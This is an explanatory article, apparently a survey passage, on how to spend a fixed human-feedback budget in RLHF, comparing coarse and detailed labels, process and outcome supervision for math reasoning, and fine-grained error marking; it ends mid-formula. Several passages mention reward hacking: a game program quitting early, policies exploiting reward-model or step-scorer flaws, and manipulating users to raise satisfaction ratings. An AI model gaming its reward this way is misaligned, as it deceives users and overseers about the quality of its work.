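# Spending a fixed human feedback budget on many coarse labels or few detailed ones

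## What a label is, what it costs and how much it teaches

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of what it does, whereas older methods rely on a reward formula that an engineer writes in advance. Chatbot developers use it to make answers more helpful and less harmful, and researchers have also applied it to image generators, video games and robots. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) attributes the method's appeal to the difficulty of writing the formula. People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not define. No one has a good formula for a robot that helps around the house, for example. A system that pursues a slightly wrong formula can score well without doing what its designers intended, as when a game-playing program quits early to avoid losing points.

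Human feedback takes time and money, and a developer with a fixed budget has to choose how much to spend on coarse labels and how much on detailed ones. A *coarse label* is one overall verdict on an output or a pair of outputs, such as a thumbs up, a right/wrong mark, or a choice of the better of two answers. A *detailed label* gives more information about each item, or takes more care or expertise to produce. The developer can also replace some human labels with labels from another AI model. The best choice depends on prices and on how often the raters make mistakes, both of which can change once models produce work that raters find hard to check.

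### From judgments to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual three-stage recipe for training language models. Developers start with a model that has learned from a large body of text, and fine-tune it on example answers that people wrote. Next, a person, called the rater, sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one, which gives a *preference comparison*. In one example from the survey, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the rater prefers the second answer. Picking the better answer is much easier than writing an ideal one, which is a large part of why comparisons became the standard label.

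The comparisons train a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers often build it from a language model by removing the output layer and putting in one that produces a score. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices, and the link between scores and choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

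Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater will choose A. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's actual choice. If the rater picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater picks B, the loss is 1.31, and the training step changes the two scores by more because the model's prediction was further off.

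The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 predict the same choices as 2 and 1, so you can't tell from comparisons alone whether both answers are good or both are terrible.

In the last stage, developers use the reward model to train the *policy*, the model whose answers people will eventually use. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because no rater takes part, each label affects far more answers than the pair it describes, and so does any labelling mistake the reward model has learned. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the fine-tuned starting model, because heavy optimisation will otherwise produce answers that score well only because of the reward model's errors.

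### Three ways to make a label more detailed

A label can be called detailed for three reasons. The rater may mark where the answer went wrong, such as a step in a calculation or a passage in an essay. The rater may score attributes separately, such as correctness and clarity. Or the rater may give the same kind of verdict more accurately, with the help of more time, a search engine or professional training. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a physician may study an answer for an hour and give only a thumbs up, while a crowd worker in a hurry may highlight a sentence.

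*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes "temporal granularity", or how small a piece of behaviour the feedback applies to, from "value granularity", or how finely the feedback itself can vary. A comparison has only two possible values, whether it is about one action or an entire episode.

Experiments often change one kind of detail and hold the others fixed. This isolates the effect of that kind, but it means a result on step-by-step labels is no evidence about paying for specialists. In practice, the kinds are harder to separate, because a rater who has to point to the error must read closely enough to find it, and so may well give a more accurate verdict too.

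Finer grades on an ordinary comparison, such as "slightly better", help by making labels more accurate rather than by adding a further kind of detail. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) treat the true quantity behind a comparison as the share of the population that would prefer answer A. If that share is 80%, a yes/no label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, which is right on average but has a variance of 0.16. If the rater can also answer "same", coded as 0.5, then in their construction the rater answers "same" 40% of the time and "A is better" 60% of the time. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. They prove more generally that finer grades help a reward model learn from a given number of labels, and their experiments with two, three and five grades agree.

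The proof assumes that raters' grades are unbiased on average, so that "slightly better" means about 75% of the population would prefer that response. The paper suggests writing that percentage into the instructions. The proof also ignores labeling costs. If choosing among five grades takes a rater much longer than choosing between two, the advantage of finer grades can disappear.

### The budget and its units

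With several types of label on offer, the developer's constraint is

p₁n₁ + p₂n₂ + … ≤ B

where p is the price of one label of a given type, n is the number bought and B is the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024), for instance, sets an expert label at one dollar and a weak label at ten cents, so every expert label given up pays for ten weak ones.

A buyer can also choose labels one at a time, using earlier answers to decide what to ask next. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) studies a buyer who wants to find the best few items in a large pool and can ask for either a thumbs up/down rating or a comparison of two items. The two types of label may differ in cost and accuracy. After each answer, the buyer subtracts its cost from the remaining budget and updates the estimates of quality. For most of the run, the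 algorithm then picks the question with the largest expected reduction in selection error per unit of cost. The intuition behind mixing the types is that ratings are useful early, to separate the plausible candidates from the rest, and comparisons are useful later, to order the candidates that are close together. Under this approach, the value of one type of label relative to the other depends on what the buyer already knows.

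*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) reports experiments on dividing a fixed annotation budget between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A wide range of splits came within 2 to 10% of the best one, and the range was wider for larger models. If that pattern holds for other pairs of label types, getting the split roughly right matters more than finding the exact optimum, especially for larger models. The result concerns model size and doesn't cover the harder case of a model that outperforms its raters.

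Which type of label looks better also depends on what the experimenters held equal. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, each with 100 people. Some typed a number for each item, such as the age of a person in a photograph. Others saw the items in pairs and chose the one with the larger value. To compare the two groups, the researchers converted the typed numbers into comparisons and counted errors.

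| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
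| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

(Taglines and search results have no true answer, so "errors" there means disagreement between raters.)

Comparing did better than scoring in every row on both measures. But the times are for a whole task, and pairing the items reduces the number of answers. If each photograph appeared in one pair, the comparing group gave five answers in 31 seconds, about 6 seconds each, while the scoring group gave ten in 70 seconds, or 7 each. On the same assumption, a tagline comparison took about 50 seconds and a tagline score about 34. So although comparing saved a lot of time per task in both cases, it saved little per answer on photographs and took longer per answer on taglines.

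A typed number also carries more information than a comparison. According to the theory in the same paper, the error in the estimated qualities is proportional to the number of items divided by the number of labels for both kinds of label, so which kind gives the smaller error depends on the noise in each answer. But the upper and lower bounds for comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000, which is too wide to show when a buyer should switch from one kind to the other. The paper's practical advice is more useful. It recommends collecting a few labels of each kind on items with known answers and measuring the noise before deciding.

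Which of two labels is the better choice can depend on whether they are compared at equal numbers, equal rater time or equal cost. Suppose a quick comparison takes a rater 20 seconds at 15 dollars an hour, and a careful check takes a specialist two minutes at 90 dollars an hour. The quick label costs about 8 cents and the careful one 3 dollars, so one careful label is compared with one quick label at equal numbers, six at equal time and 36 at equal cost. If an experiment finds a careful label twice as useful as a quick one, the careful label is better at equal numbers but much worse at equal time or cost. Even within one type of label, cost may not vary in proportion to time. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a single preference pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated 10 to 70 cents.

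### How much one label teaches

The simplest case to calculate is *random error*, meaning mistakes that average out as more labels come in. Consider a yes/no question, with both answers equally likely beforehand, and a rater who is right with probability q. Information theory measures what the label teaches in bits, where one bit is a fully reliable answer to such a question:

information = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

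A quick label that is right 70% of the time carries about 0.12 bits of information, and a careful one that is right 95% of the time carries about 0.71. A buyer who faces only random error should therefore pay up to about six times as much for the careful label.

This exchange rate is very sensitive to the quality of the quick label. At 55% accuracy, a label carries only 0.007 bits, and the 95% label is worth about a hundred of them. That bears directly on what happens as models improve. If the outputs become harder to judge, so that hurried raters fall from 70% to 55% while careful ones stay at 95%, a careful label that was overpriced at twenty times the cost becomes a bargain. (If careful raters slip as well, the shift is smaller.)

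Asking several quick raters about the same item and taking the majority is another way to get a more accurate verdict. If three raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). That verdict provides about 0.25 bits of information, whereas the same three labels would provide 0.36 bits in total if each were for a different item.

Part of the loss comes from discarding the vote count, since a unanimous verdict is much more reliable than a split one. A developer who keeps all three votes gets about 0.31 bits. The rest of the loss comes from later raters partly repeating what earlier ones said. A majority vote of these raters needs fifteen votes on one item to reach 95% accuracy, while six single labels on separate items carry the same information.

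This arithmetic leaves out several things. The most serious is *systematic error*, mistakes that all lean one way and remain however many labels the developer collects. Another is the price of the items themselves. If finding or writing a new item costs about 85% as much as a label, three votes on one item give as much information per dollar as single labels on separate items. If the developer keeps the vote count, the break-even point drops to about 27%. The price of items rarely matters for chatbot answers, which a model generates cheaply, but it can matter a great deal when an expert has to write each prompt.

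The calculation also treats errors as independent, but a real rater labels many items and has the same habits on all of them, so a thousand labels from ten people can hold much less information than a thousand labels from a thousand people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much this matters for testing models. They resampled ratings of social media comments that had been grouped into batches of 20, with the same people rating every comment in a batch, and measured how many ratings a significance test needs to detect that one simulated model is worse than another. For a difference in accuracy, 500 ratings were enough when raters were drawn separately for each comment, but the test needed 2,500 when raters were kept together with their batches.

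Finally, information is worth paying for only if it bears on the decision. Goldberger and Rudi describe making this mistake while designing their algorithm. Ratings give information about the average quality of the whole pool and comparisons do not, so a rule that counts all reduction in uncertainty will favour ratings, even though the average doesn't affect which items are best. Similarly, the hundredth label on a kind of prompt that a reward model already scores well adds little, however accurate the label is.

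### One label each, or several on the same item

Experiments on training mostly support labelling more examples once rather than fewer examples several times. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, fixed a budget of 12,000 labels and trained three language models of different sizes on four tasks, including spotting offensive posts and answering questions about news articles. Labelling 12,000 examples once always beat labelling 4,000 examples three times, though the gaps were small. With single labels, the average score was 81.5 on offensive posts and 58.7 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 80.4 and 56.9 with triple labels.

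Chen and colleagues also tried a compromise. They labelled 10,000 examples once each, trained a model, picked the 1,000 examples that the model fitted worst, and bought two more labels for each. This scored 81.6 and 59.1 on the same two tasks, a little above single labelling. Repeat labels seem to be worth buying only where there is a specific reason to doubt the first label.

*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) gives some theory for the training case. Its algorithm trains a model on the noisy labels, estimates each worker's reliability from how often that worker disagrees with the model, and retrains with more weight on the reliable workers. For yes/no questions and equally skilled workers, the error bound is lowest with one label per item whenever workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. The 70% rater in the worked example is below that threshold.

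In their experiments, however, single labels still worked better at much lower accuracy. In one test with ten categories of image, a fifth of the simulated workers were always right and the others guessed, so on average only 28% of labels were correct. One label per image was still the best use of the budget. This result depends on the algorithm. With a standard method that estimates workers' accuracy only from their agreement with one another, going from one label per image to five improved the model, because that method can't distinguish good workers from guessers when each image has only one label.

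*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) considers a tester who has a budget of k labels to evaluate which of two binary classifiers, programs that answer yes or no, is more accurate. The tester puts m labels on each of k/m items, takes the majority label as the correct answer, and picks the classifier with more correct answers. The paper proves that, for a large enough budget, the tester is most likely to pick the better classifier when each item gets only one label (m = 1).

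The 70% rater shows why labeling more items is better than collecting more votes per item. Items on which the two classifiers agree don't affect the comparison. Averaged over all items, each one adds (2q − 1) times the true accuracy gap to the better classifier's lead. A majority of three raises q from 0.70 to 0.784, so 2q − 1 rises from 0.40 to 0.568, a factor of 1.42. Labeling three times as many items instead improves the signal-to-noise ratio by the square root of three, about 1.73. The gain from a majority of three never exceeds 1.5 at any accuracy above chance, so the extra items always help more. This argument compares bounds and is not a proof. Dorner and Hardt prove the result with Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which the chance of picking the wrong classifier shrinks. They also computed results for nearly five billion combinations of settings, many with small samples,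 and found no credible exception.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Items and labels are drawn independently, each label is right more often than not, and new items cost almost nothing. The labels must also not favour the worse classifier, as they could if it had learned the raters' mistakes by training on the test set. A further condition excludes cases in which difficulty varies much more among the items that the better classifier gets wrong.

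The theorem is about ranking, so it doesn't help a tester who wants to know a classifier's accuracy. When labels are right 70% of the time and errors are independent, classifiers with 90% and 80% accuracy are still ranked correctly, but they score only 66% and 62%.

The theorem is also about testing finished classifiers and doesn't directly apply to training them. A reward model that predicts which of two answers a rater prefers is a binary classifier, so the result applies to choosing between two reward models on a held-out set of comparisons. For the labels that train a reward model, Dorner and Hardt point to mixed evidence. They cite Chen and colleagues on one side and, on the other, a 2008 study by Sheng and colleagues in which certain decision-tree learners did better with many labels per item when the labels were very noisy.

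Work at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology appears to contradict the theorem. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated model comparisons based on five datasets, most of them on subjective questions such as toxicity and offensiveness. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for a reliable comparison on at least one measure, but this almost always required more than ten raters per item. Much of the conflict goes away once the goal is explicit. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend more items when the tester wants to know whether a model matches the majority verdict. They recommend more raters per item when the tester wants to know whether it matches the range of opinion, since a single label per item can't show how people divide over that item, however many items are labelled.

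The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* also differ from Dorner and Hardt's setting in how the models respond. Each simulated model gives as many responses to an item as there are raters, and those responses vary at random. Adding raters per item therefore reduces the noise in both the models' responses and the raters'. Dorner and Hardt's classifiers give one fixed answer per item, so extra labels on that item can only reduce the raters' noise.

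## Labelling each reasoning step or only the final answer

Researchers have studied the choice between coarse and detailed labels most closely in mathematics, where a language model writes out its solution as a series of steps. A rater can judge either the final answer alone, which gives an *outcome label*, or each step, which gives *step labels*. Textbook and competition problems come with known answers, so a program can usually produce the outcome labels without a rater. When this work began, step labels still needed one.

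### Uesato et al.: school problems

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of labelling each step with labelling only the final answer. It used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, he goes out three times a day, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained only on final answers worked out that he uses 6 a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and answered 12. Because 12 is correct, a label on the final answer rewards the whole solution, including the nonsensical statement, which a step label would mark as wrong.

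To collect step labels, the researchers showed raters a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and every later step counted as incorrect. After some cleaning, this produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. A program produced the outcome labels by checking 96 solutions to each of about 7,100 training problems.

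At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. Its final answer was either the most common one or the one whose solutions had the highest total score from a reward model, which scored each solution by its estimated chance of being right.

| Training of the policy | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a bad step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
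| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model, outcome labels | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model, outcome labels | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model, step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The last two rows use the same policy and samples and differ only in the reward model. Step labels made little difference. The gap in bad reasoning is well within the noise, since the 4.4% could be as low as 0.6% if both raters had to object or as high as 8.3% if only one did. The amounts of data also differed, as the outcome-trained model was trained on hundreds of times as many solutions. The step-trained model started from the outcome-trained model's parameters, so its step labels supplemented the outcome labels rather than replacing them.

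The policy trained only on final answers got nearly as many answers right, but its reasoning was much worse. Training it against the outcome-trained reward model instead of the answer key cut bad reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. The reward model had seen only outcome labels, yet its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer. They also warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers. In other fields, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome. For example, manipulating users may raise their satisfaction ratings.

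### Lightman et al.: competition problems

Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, reached a much more favourable verdict on step labels. They worked at OpenAI with GPT-4 and the harder MATH dataset. One of their examples asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The answer is 14. Suppose a model makes a slip in expanding the bracket:

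| Step | Training target from an outcome label | Step label |
|---|---|---|
| Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7 | wrong | correct |
| x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | wrong | correct |
| 5x = 2(3x − 7) | wrong | correct |
| 5x = 6x − 7 | wrong | wrong |
| x = 7 | wrong | none |

When a solution's final answer is wrong, an outcome label trains the reward model to predict "wrong" at every point in the solution, including any correct steps. The model can learn which step was at fault only by comparing many solutions. The step labels give the location directly. They stop at the first error, which keeps the comparison with outcome labels simple. Both kinds of label give the same information about a correct solution, and for a wrong one the step labels add only the location of the first mistake.

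PRM800K, the dataset the researchers released, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Raters marked each step positive, negative or neutral. They could see the correct final answer but no reference solution. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

A step-scoring model, often called a process reward model, learns from these labels much as an ordinary language model learns to predict text. At the end of each step it predicts the rater's label, and training raises the probability of the label the rater actually gave. To score a full solution, the researchers multiplied the probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 0.82. If one of the ten drops to 10%, the score falls to 0.08. The system samples many solutions, scores them all and submits the one with the highest score. (Multiplying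 penalises long solutions a little, but using the lowest step score instead barely changed the results.)

The step-trained model solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems by choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports the gain over outcome labels as about 8%. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the step-trained model scored 72.9%, the outcome-trained model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

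As in the DeepMind study, the two training sets weren't matched. The outcome-trained model had about ten times as many solutions, drawn at random, while the researchers had picked most of the step-labelled ones for being instructive. So they ran a second, smaller comparison in which the large step-scoring model replaced the raters. They trained small reward models on the same solutions, between 1 and 200 per problem, and varied only the labels. One group got the large model's label for each step, another got its overall label, which was "correct" only if every step passed, and the third got a label based on checking the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. The large model's overall labels gave noticeably better results than the answer check because they marked solutions as incorrect when bad reasoning led to a right answer.

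This is the fairest test of the two kinds of label, but the size of the advantage might not carry over to human raters, because a small model may imitate the judgments of a larger model of similar design more easily than those of people.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to scale, since their dataset has nearly fifty times as many step-labelled solutions as DeepMind's. In their small comparison, a few step-labelled solutions worked about as well as many outcome-labelled ones, which is roughly what DeepMind found. Step labels did better once there were as many step-labelled solutions as outcome-labelled ones.

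Problem difficulty probably matters too. Suppose solutions have ten steps, and the first error is equally likely to fall on any of them. If the policy solves half the problems, a reliable verdict on one solution carries 1 bit of information, and a verdict plus the location of the error carries about 2.7. If the policy solves only 5%, a verdict carries just 0.29 bits because nearly every one is "wrong", while adding the location brings the total to 3.4. If the policy solves 95%, the figures are 0.29 and 0.45. Step labels are therefore most valuable, relative to verdicts, on problems the policy usually fails. They become less valuable as the policy improves on a fixed set of problems, and more valuable again when it moves to harder ones, provided raters can still find the errors. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the OpenAI team saw an advantage for step labels at every level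 of difficulty.

The case for outcome labels is strongest when a program can check the answer, because the labels are then free. Otherwise, a rater has to read the reasoning to reach a verdict, and a rater who finds a mistake already knows where it is. Lightman and colleagues point out that labelling up to the first error then costs about as much as giving a verdict, so there is little reason to buy the verdict alone.

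### Which solutions to label

The OpenAI researchers also considered which solutions to have labelled. Labelling a solution with an obvious mistake adds little information, because the reward model already scores it low. They therefore looked for "convincing" wrong answers, which the current reward model scores highly even though the final answer is wrong. The reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. PRM800K consists mostly of such solutions. Only about 14% of its solutions end in a correct answer, though raters labelled 73% of the individual steps correct.

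To measure how much this selection helped, the researchers again used the large model as the rater. A small reward model, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 more solutions to each problem. Of the solutions sent for labelling, 80% were the most convincing wrong ones and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. The researchers then plotted accuracy against the number of labelled solutions, with and without selection. From the slopes of the two lines, they estimate that selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

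That figure comes from a fitted line and not from a direct count of labels saved. The largest selected dataset fell slightly below the line, perhaps because 200 solutions out of 1,000 leave less room to be choosy. Retraining the selecting model as labels came in ought to have helped, but it proved unstable and brought no gain. The method also depends on an answer key to find the wrong solutions, and it ignores the possibility that people need longer to find a well-hidden error than an obvious one. (Active selection of preference comparisons raises different problems, since there is no answer key.)

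### Replacing the raters

Most later work tries to get step labels without human annotators. The usual method is to take a solution up to a given step, have a model finish it several times and count how often the final answer is right. If most continuations succeed, the step was probably sound. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) uses the percentage of successes as the step's score, which requires no more human labelling than outcome labels do. *AutoPSV* (2024) avoids the repeated sampling. It trains a reward model on outcome labels, uses it to predict the chance of success after each step, and treats a sharp drop as the first error.

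Both methods measure whether a solution is likely to reach the right answer, which isn't the same as whether a step is correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can mislabel steps. A bad step can get a good label if the model later corrects it and reaches the right answer, and a good step can get a bad label if the model later makes a mistake and gets the answer wrong.

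A common version of the method samples eight continuations and labels the step correct if any of them reaches the right answer. If a model recovers from a certain mistake 20% of the time, the mistake will be labelled correct 83% of the time. If a step is sound but the problem is so hard that the model solves it from there only 5% of the time, the step will be labelled wrong 66% of the time. A stronger model therefore mislabels fewer good steps but more bad ones. This is consistent with Xie and colleagues' comparison of these labels with human labels from PRM800K. Accuracy was between 61% and 67% for all seven models they tried, and a 32-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than a 1.5-billion-parameter math model.

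These errors are systematic, so more sampling won't remove them. Xie and colleagues used a second model to check the continuations and discount any success that depended on correcting the step in question. They then trained a reward model, replaced the labels that differed greatly from its scores with those scores, and repeated the process. They tested the result on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The score, which combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, rose from 30.4 with the raw labels to 44.3 after the second model's check and 57.4 after the repeated training.

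The corrected model was less impressive at choosing among solutions. Given eight solutions per problem on four sets of mathematics problems, it picked a right answer 75.9% of the time on average, compared with 75.8% for a simple majority vote. The model trained on raw labels scored 71.5%, below the 72.7% the policy scored with a single solution per problem.

A reasoning model can also judge the steps directly, as a rater would. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines this with active selection in a system called ActPRM, which uses the open reasoning model QwQ-32B as the labeller. ActPRM's reward model has many output heads on a shared base, and each head scores every step. The system sends a solution for labelling only if, at some step up to the first predicted error, the average score is less than 95% confident or the heads'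 scores differ by more than a small threshold. In a trial with 100,000 solutions, this matched the result of labelling all of them, using half as many labels.

The researchers then ran ActPRM on just over a million unlabelled solutions and had QwQ-32B label the 563,030 uncertain ones. The final model scored 75.0% on ProcessBench, compared with 73.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a model of the same size. The researchers estimate that ActPRM's labels cost 6% as much as the Qwen model's.

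The 6% estimate compares how much text the labelling models generated, so it doesn't measure savings in rater time. Most of the saving must come from how the two teams made their labels rather than from active selection. Selection skipped only 47% of the solutions, so labelling all of them would still have taken only about 11% as much generated text as the rival used. The rival team labelled 860,000 solutions twice, once by sampling continuations and once with a model as judge, and threw away the 40% on which the methods disagreed. Labelling for ActPRM took 20% as much generated text as it did for another rival, which used only models as judges and scored 74.3%.

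A model of the same size trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5% on ProcessBench, far below ActPRM, and one trained on raw continuation labels scored 28.9%. By 2025, then, a developer could get a better step-scoring model without paying raters at all. This doesn't show that QwQ-32B judges steps more accurately than the human raters did, because ActPRM had several times as many labelled solutions, to a wider range of problems. QwQ-32B itself scored 81.6%, and models trained on its labels learn its mistakes. Formal verification tools are more dependable labellers for some kinds of reasoning, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes recent work that uses them in place of human annotation to train step-scoring models.

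*VeriGate* (2026) notes that a policy trained directly on a step-scoring model's scores can exploit systematic flaws in them without reasoning any better. Other reward models have the same weakness.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proved that even error-free scores can mislead if the developer uses them in the wrong way. Suppose one opening step leaves a model with a 90% chance of success whatever it does next. Another leaves it with a 50% chance, but a perfect second step would then make success certain. If the reward for each step is the chance of success after it, the safe opening earns 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 and the better plan earns 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5, so training favours the worse plan. The developer can fix this by rewarding the *change* in the chance of success. The changes add up to the final chance minus the starting chance, so the better plan earns more.

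### Are outcome labels enough in theory?

The same paper's main theorem challenges the case for step labels altogether. In its model, each of a solution's H steps has a hidden reward, and an outcome label reveals only the total. The learner searches for a rule that assigns a reward to every step so that the totals match the labels, and then uses the inferred rewards as if a rater had supplied them. Jia and colleagues prove that the resulting error in judging a policy is at most of the order of

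H^(3/2) × √(C × log|R| / n)

where n is the number of labelled solutions and |R| is the number of candidate rules. C measures coverage: it is the largest ratio between how often the policy of interest takes some action in some situation and how often the same thing occurs in the data. The error grows with a modest power of the number of steps and not exponentially. The authors conclude that any advantage of step labels seen in practice probably reflects poor algorithms and not a shortage of information.

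Surprisingly, matching the totals is enough. A rule could overrate one step by 0.3, underrate the next by 0.3 and still get the total right, but these errors don't change its rankings, because different solutions pass through the same intermediate situation. If two beginnings and two endings meet there, the data contain all four combinations, and the errors have to cancel in every one. Both beginnings must then have the same error and both endings the opposite one, so the rule still ranks the two beginnings correctly against each other, and likewise the two endings.

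The theorem assumes that the data come from a fixed collection covering the situations the new policy will reach, that the step rewards sum to the total reward, and that the true rule is among the candidates. The coverage assumption fits language models poorly. A model's situation is everything it has written so far, so two solutions that differ in their first word can never reach the same situation later. In discussing a related training method, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering situations then amounts to covering entire solutions, which can be exponentially harder.

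Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show how the number of solutions needed grows with H, the number of steps in each solution. To come within ε of the best policy, a learner with outcome labels needs a number of solutions proportional to H⁴/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The known lower bound with step labels is H³/ε², so having only outcome labels adds one factor of H. Preference comparisons between whole solutions have the same dependence on H as outcome labels.

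That factor can be weighed against the price of each kind of label. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a compliance assistant that reasons through 12 legal steps. By this scaling, outcome labels would require about 12 times as many solutions. If a lawyer charges as much to judge one step as to judge the final ruling, the two schemes cost the same. If the lawyer must read the reasoning anyway and charges little extra to mark the error, step labels are much cheaper. If a program can check the ruling for free, outcome labels are much cheaper. These are worst-case rates with unknown constants, so they are more useful for judging which scheme is cheaper than for estimating what either would cost.

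In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied learners that gather their own data. With good coverage, using outcome labels again increases the number of attempts needed by only about a factor of H. But they also constructed a two-step problem in which the reward depends on d unknown numbers. A learner given step rewards can solve it in a number of attempts proportional to d², while a learner given only outcome rewards needs a number that grows exponentially with d.

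Outcome labels can fail when a solution counts only if every step succeeds, and this is the failure case closest to mathematics. Ren and Xie prove that a learner may then need a number of outcome-labelled solutions proportional to 2^H, where H is the number of steps, even with good coverage of individual situations. For example, if a solution has 20 steps and each offers two options, only one of them right, a policy that picks at random succeeds about once in a million tries. Until it does, every outcome label is "wrong" and teaches almost nothing, whereas labels on all 20 steps of a single attempt would reveal the right option at each step. Real policies don't guess at random, and one that solves a fifth of its problems gets plenty of information from outcomes, so the bound matters for problems that the policy almost never solves.

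A developer facing such problems can label only some of the steps. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) treats the two kinds of supervision as ends of a scale, with a label every k steps in between. If each label in the 20-step chain covered the previous five steps, a random policy would get all five right once in 32 tries on average.

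## Marking errors and writing critiques instead of picking the better answer

Outside mathematics, answers rarely come in numbered steps, and usually there is no answer key. A rater can still say more than "A is better" by marking the wrong passages or writing a comment on what to change. Both look like much more work than a click, and the amount of extra work depends mostly on the length of the answers.

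### Wu et al.: three kinds of error

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, compared marked errors with preference comparisons on long-form question answering. The questions are ambiguous ones, such as who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, the year Robert Borden retired and Arthur Meighen took over. The model sees the question and some Wikipedia passages and writes a short paragraph. (Human-written answers average about 65 words.)

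The researchers fine-tuned T5-large, a small language model, on 1,000 human-written answers. They then used it to generate one answer to each of the 2,853 remaining training questions, and 15 crowd workers who had passed a test marked the errors. Workers could highlight any stretch of text, and two workers seldom chose exactly the same words. They agreed much more often on whether a given sentence contained an error, so the researchers converted the marks into labels on fixed units of text.

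| Kind of error | Unit | Agreement between two workers | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% | 0.3 |
| False, or unsupported by the passages | Sentence | 92% | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 0.3 |

The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. The first two models return +1 for a unit of text without that error and −1 for a unit with it. The third scores the whole answer. The workers also wrote corrected answers, which the researchers used to determine which of two sampled answers left out less information. This produced 6,821 comparisons for training the third model.

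In training, the policy receives each reward at the last word of the unit it concerns:

reward at word t = Σₖ wₖ × Rₖ(unit ending at t) − β × log(P(t) / P₀(t))

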